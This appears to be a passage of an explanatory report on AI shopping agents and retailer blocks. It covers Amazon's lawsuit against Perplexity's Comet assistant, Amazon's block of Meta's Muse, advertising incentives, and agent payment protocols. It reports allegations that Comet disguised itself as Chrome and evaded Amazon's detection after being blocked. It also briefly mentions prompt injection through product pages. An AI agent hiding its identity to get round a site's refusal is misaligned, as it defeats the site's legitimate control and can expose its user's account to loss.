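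The site can instead challenge a suspicious visitor with a CAPTCHA or a code sent to the customer's phone. This stops most unattended agents without turning customers away, but it interrupts human shoppers and does little to stop an agent whose user is willing to type in the code.

Retailers therefore rely heavily on agents to identify themselves. But an agent that does is easy to block, which gives developers a reason not to identify their agents.

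### The case against Perplexity

Amazon had already fought over this with Perplexity, an AI startup whose browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop for the user. According to Amazon's complaint, the dispute began in November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity tool, Buy with Pro, placed orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed. Retail Insight Network reports that Amazon first detected Comet in its store in August 2025 and that Amazon accuses Perplexity of releasing new versions to avoid detection. Comet allegedly sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly altered the string after Amazon blocked the assistant.

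Amazon sent a cease-and-desist letter on October 31, 2025, and sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law. The federal law covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorization and obtains information from it. To sue under it, a company must also show a loss of at least $5,000, and Amazon had spent more than that on staff time detecting and blocking Comet.

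In March 2026, district judge Maxine Chesney called the case close but ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of Amazon. She found strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". Perplexity objected that the ruling would let any platform shut out agents regardless of what users wanted, according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Asks Federal Court to Lift Amazon Shopping Agent Ban*. The Ninth Circuit appeals court paused the order before it took effect (Bloomberg Law, *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now*, 2026).

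At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, and said much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, Stockopedia reports. On August 4, Tung and two other judges unanimously rejected that analogy and threw out the order. Judge Smith's (2026) opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* relies on how the Comet browser works. Comet runs on the user's computer and requests pages from Amazon as any browser does. The assistant takes screenshots, sends them to Perplexity's servers and gets back instructions on where to go next. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, the opinion treats the user as the one who "accesses" Amazon and the assistant as the user's tool.

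Smith also pointed out that Amazon's interpretation could make customers criminally liable for helping Perplexity break in. Congress probably did not intend that for people who use an assistant to shop.

Some coverage overstated the ruling. Deutscher described the case as dismissed, but the judges lifted only the temporary ban and returned the case to the lower court. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, wrote that retailers now face agent traffic "no statute lets them bar". But the judges limited their opinion to Comet on the facts then before them, left open other kinds of claim, and said that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service.

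The judges also did not decide whether Comet's disguise was unlawful. Disguise is relevant to whether access was authorized, because an agent that hides its identity defeats the retailer's technical block, and doing so after a clear refusal is evidence that its developer knew it was unwelcome. But the judges found that Perplexity hadn't accessed Amazon's computers at all, so they did not need to consider authorization.

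Amazon asked for a rehearing, arguing in a petition quoted by MLex (2026) that website owners are "best positioned" to guard against rogue agents. On September 10 the court left its ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that the activity of Perplexity's own servers showed to be false. If Amazon can show that those servers did contact its store, it will undermine the main fact behind the ruling. But Amazon's own expert had earlier conceded that Perplexity made no direct requests, according to PPC Land's *Why Amazon's $69 billion ad business hangs on a browser lawsuit*. The case has not reached a final judgment.

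The ruling may protect Meta less than Perplexity. Muse runs in Meta's data centers, so when it shops in its cloud browser, a computer that Meta owns requests the page from Amazon. Meta could still argue that Muse is a tool acting on the user's orders, but it couldn't argue that its own computers never connect to Amazon's. No court has considered this, because Amazon has blocked Muse without suing Meta.

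The pop-up cites Amazon's terms of service, which are a simpler basis for a block. Those terms are an agreement with the customer, so the customer would be the one breaking them. Anyone who uses an agent to get past the block therefore risks losing their account, along with its order history and any subscriptions.

### What each side stands to lose

Customers can argue that people have always had help with shopping, and that someone who can legally ask a friend to order batteries from their account may reasonably expect to be able to ask software. When Amazon sued, Perplexity made the argument in commercial terms: "Easier shopping means more transactions and happier customers" (Insurance Journal's *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over ‘Agentic’ Shopping Tool* (2025)). Smith also wrote that a ban would limit consumer choice. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute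 opposed Amazon's broad reading of the hacking laws (*Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Agents*).

Amazon spokesperson Lara Hendrickson compared shopping agents to food delivery apps, which, in Amazon's view, should respect a restaurant's decision whether to take part. The comparison fits Buy with Pro, which put Perplexity between the store and the buyer, better than it fits Muse, which acts for someone who already has an Amazon account. Amazon's own agent, Buy For Me, lets people buy from other brands inside Amazon's app, so the same principle would require Amazon to respect those brands' refusals.

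Amazon's security concern is reasonable in principle, since a hostile product page could contain a prompt injection and the agent has access to a saved card. But its evidence against Comet was thin. Perplexity argued that Amazon's expert could not fully reproduce the risks. Smith noted that only one of the expert's examples involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

Wrong orders are a more ordinary problem. If an agent picks the wrong size, the retailer may have to handle the complaint and return, even though its website worked correctly. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, complained that outside agents often give wrong prices and product details, according to Customer Experience Dive, but Amazon has not published an error rate. In the Perplexity case, Amazon offered statements that the assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product. Smith considered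 those statements weak evidence that Amazon would lose customers or goodwill.

Advertising is probably a large part of Amazon's motive. Sellers pay Amazon to place their products near the top of its search results, and an agent could ignore those placements. Herrera (2026) reports in *Meta and Amazon discuss ending Muse shopping bot blockade* that advertising brings in $68.6 billion a year, nearly 10% of Amazon's revenue. Herrera also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast that agents will handle 10% to 20% of US online shopping by 2030. If Amazon's current advertising income fell by the same share, it would lose about $7 billion to $14 billion a year. This is a rough upper estimate, because agents might still respond to some advertising.

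So far the threat to Amazon is small. Jassy said in October that few customers buy through outside agents because the experience is "still not great". All purchases through Instinct, including travel, amount to less than 0.2% of Amazon's revenue. Muse could change this quickly, since Mark Zuckerberg says shopping is its most common use.

### The talks since September

Herrera reported that by late November Amazon and Meta had met several times to discuss connecting Muse to Amazon's store. They were negotiating over advertising and search results, and both chief executives would probably have to approve a deal. Jassy said in November that outside agents could be allowed in if they offered a "fair exchange of value".

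A deal that restored access could still leave the user worse off. If Meta agreed that Muse would show sponsored products first, someone who asked for the best cheap kettle might get the one whose maker had paid Amazon. Users can dismiss an advertisement on a web page, but they may not notice when one has influenced an assistant's recommendation.

Amazon is also working to block agents from Google and OpenAI, according to TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026). JPMorgan Chase and Resy refuse agents, while eBay's user agreement has, since February 2026, prohibited only "buy-for-me agents" that don't have its permission. Many companies that admit agents do so through a partnership with one developer, as Instacart does with Google's Gemini. As a result, some assistants may be able to complete an errand that others can't.

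### Agreed interfaces and payment protocols

A store that wants orders from agents can take them through an interface separate from its website. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a common format for such orders. The agent sends the store a structured list of items, and the store returns the price, tax and delivery options. Once the user confirms, the agent sends a payment token, a substitute for the card number that works only at that store and up to a set amount. The store then accepts or declines the order. The agent can't misread a button because it doesn't use the store's web pages, and the store knows the order comes from an agent.

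Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced the same month, focuses on proving what the user approved. The user digitally signs a record, called a mandate, that lists the items and the price. For purchases made while the user is away, the mandate sets limits in advance, such as two concert tickets for no more than $200. If Instacart had required a mandate, Operator could not have bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs without his signed approval. A mandate would also help settle who should pay for a wrong order, since it shows whether the agent or the user chose the wrong item.

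Both protocols work only where stores adopt them, much as Siri AI depends on developers to declare actions. Etsy sellers were the first to take orders inside ChatGPT. Walmart followed, but found that shoppers completed purchases inside ChatGPT only about a third as often as when they clicked through to its own site. In March 2026 OpenAI let merchants go back to using their own checkouts because the first version of its checkout had not been flexible enough. Eight months later, OpenAI made a second attempt at handling payments with ChatGPT Wallet.

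Walmart's shoppers were still choosing products themselves in a chat window, and they may have wanted to see a full product page or add other items to the cart. Walmart's experience therefore doesn't show that agents are bad at buying things. Someone who delegates the whole purchase may care much less about where the checkout happens. But a store that earns more when people visit its own site has little reason to make delegation easy.

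### When the other party refuses

When stores block an assistant, they limit its reliability no matter how good its model is. If an assistant correctly completes 98% of orders at stores that allow it, but a third of its user's orders are for stores that don't, it will complete about 65% overall. A perfect model would raise that only to 67%.

An open block is at least predictable, because a user who has seen Amazon's pop-up once knows to place Amazon orders personally. An agent that hides its identity may seem more capable, but it can lose access whenever the store improves its detection, perhaps mid-errand. If the agent has already bought a camera from one store when Amazon refuses to sell it the matching lens, the user is left with a camera and no lens. The harness could reduce this risk by confirming that every store on the list will accept the agent's orders before it pays any of them.
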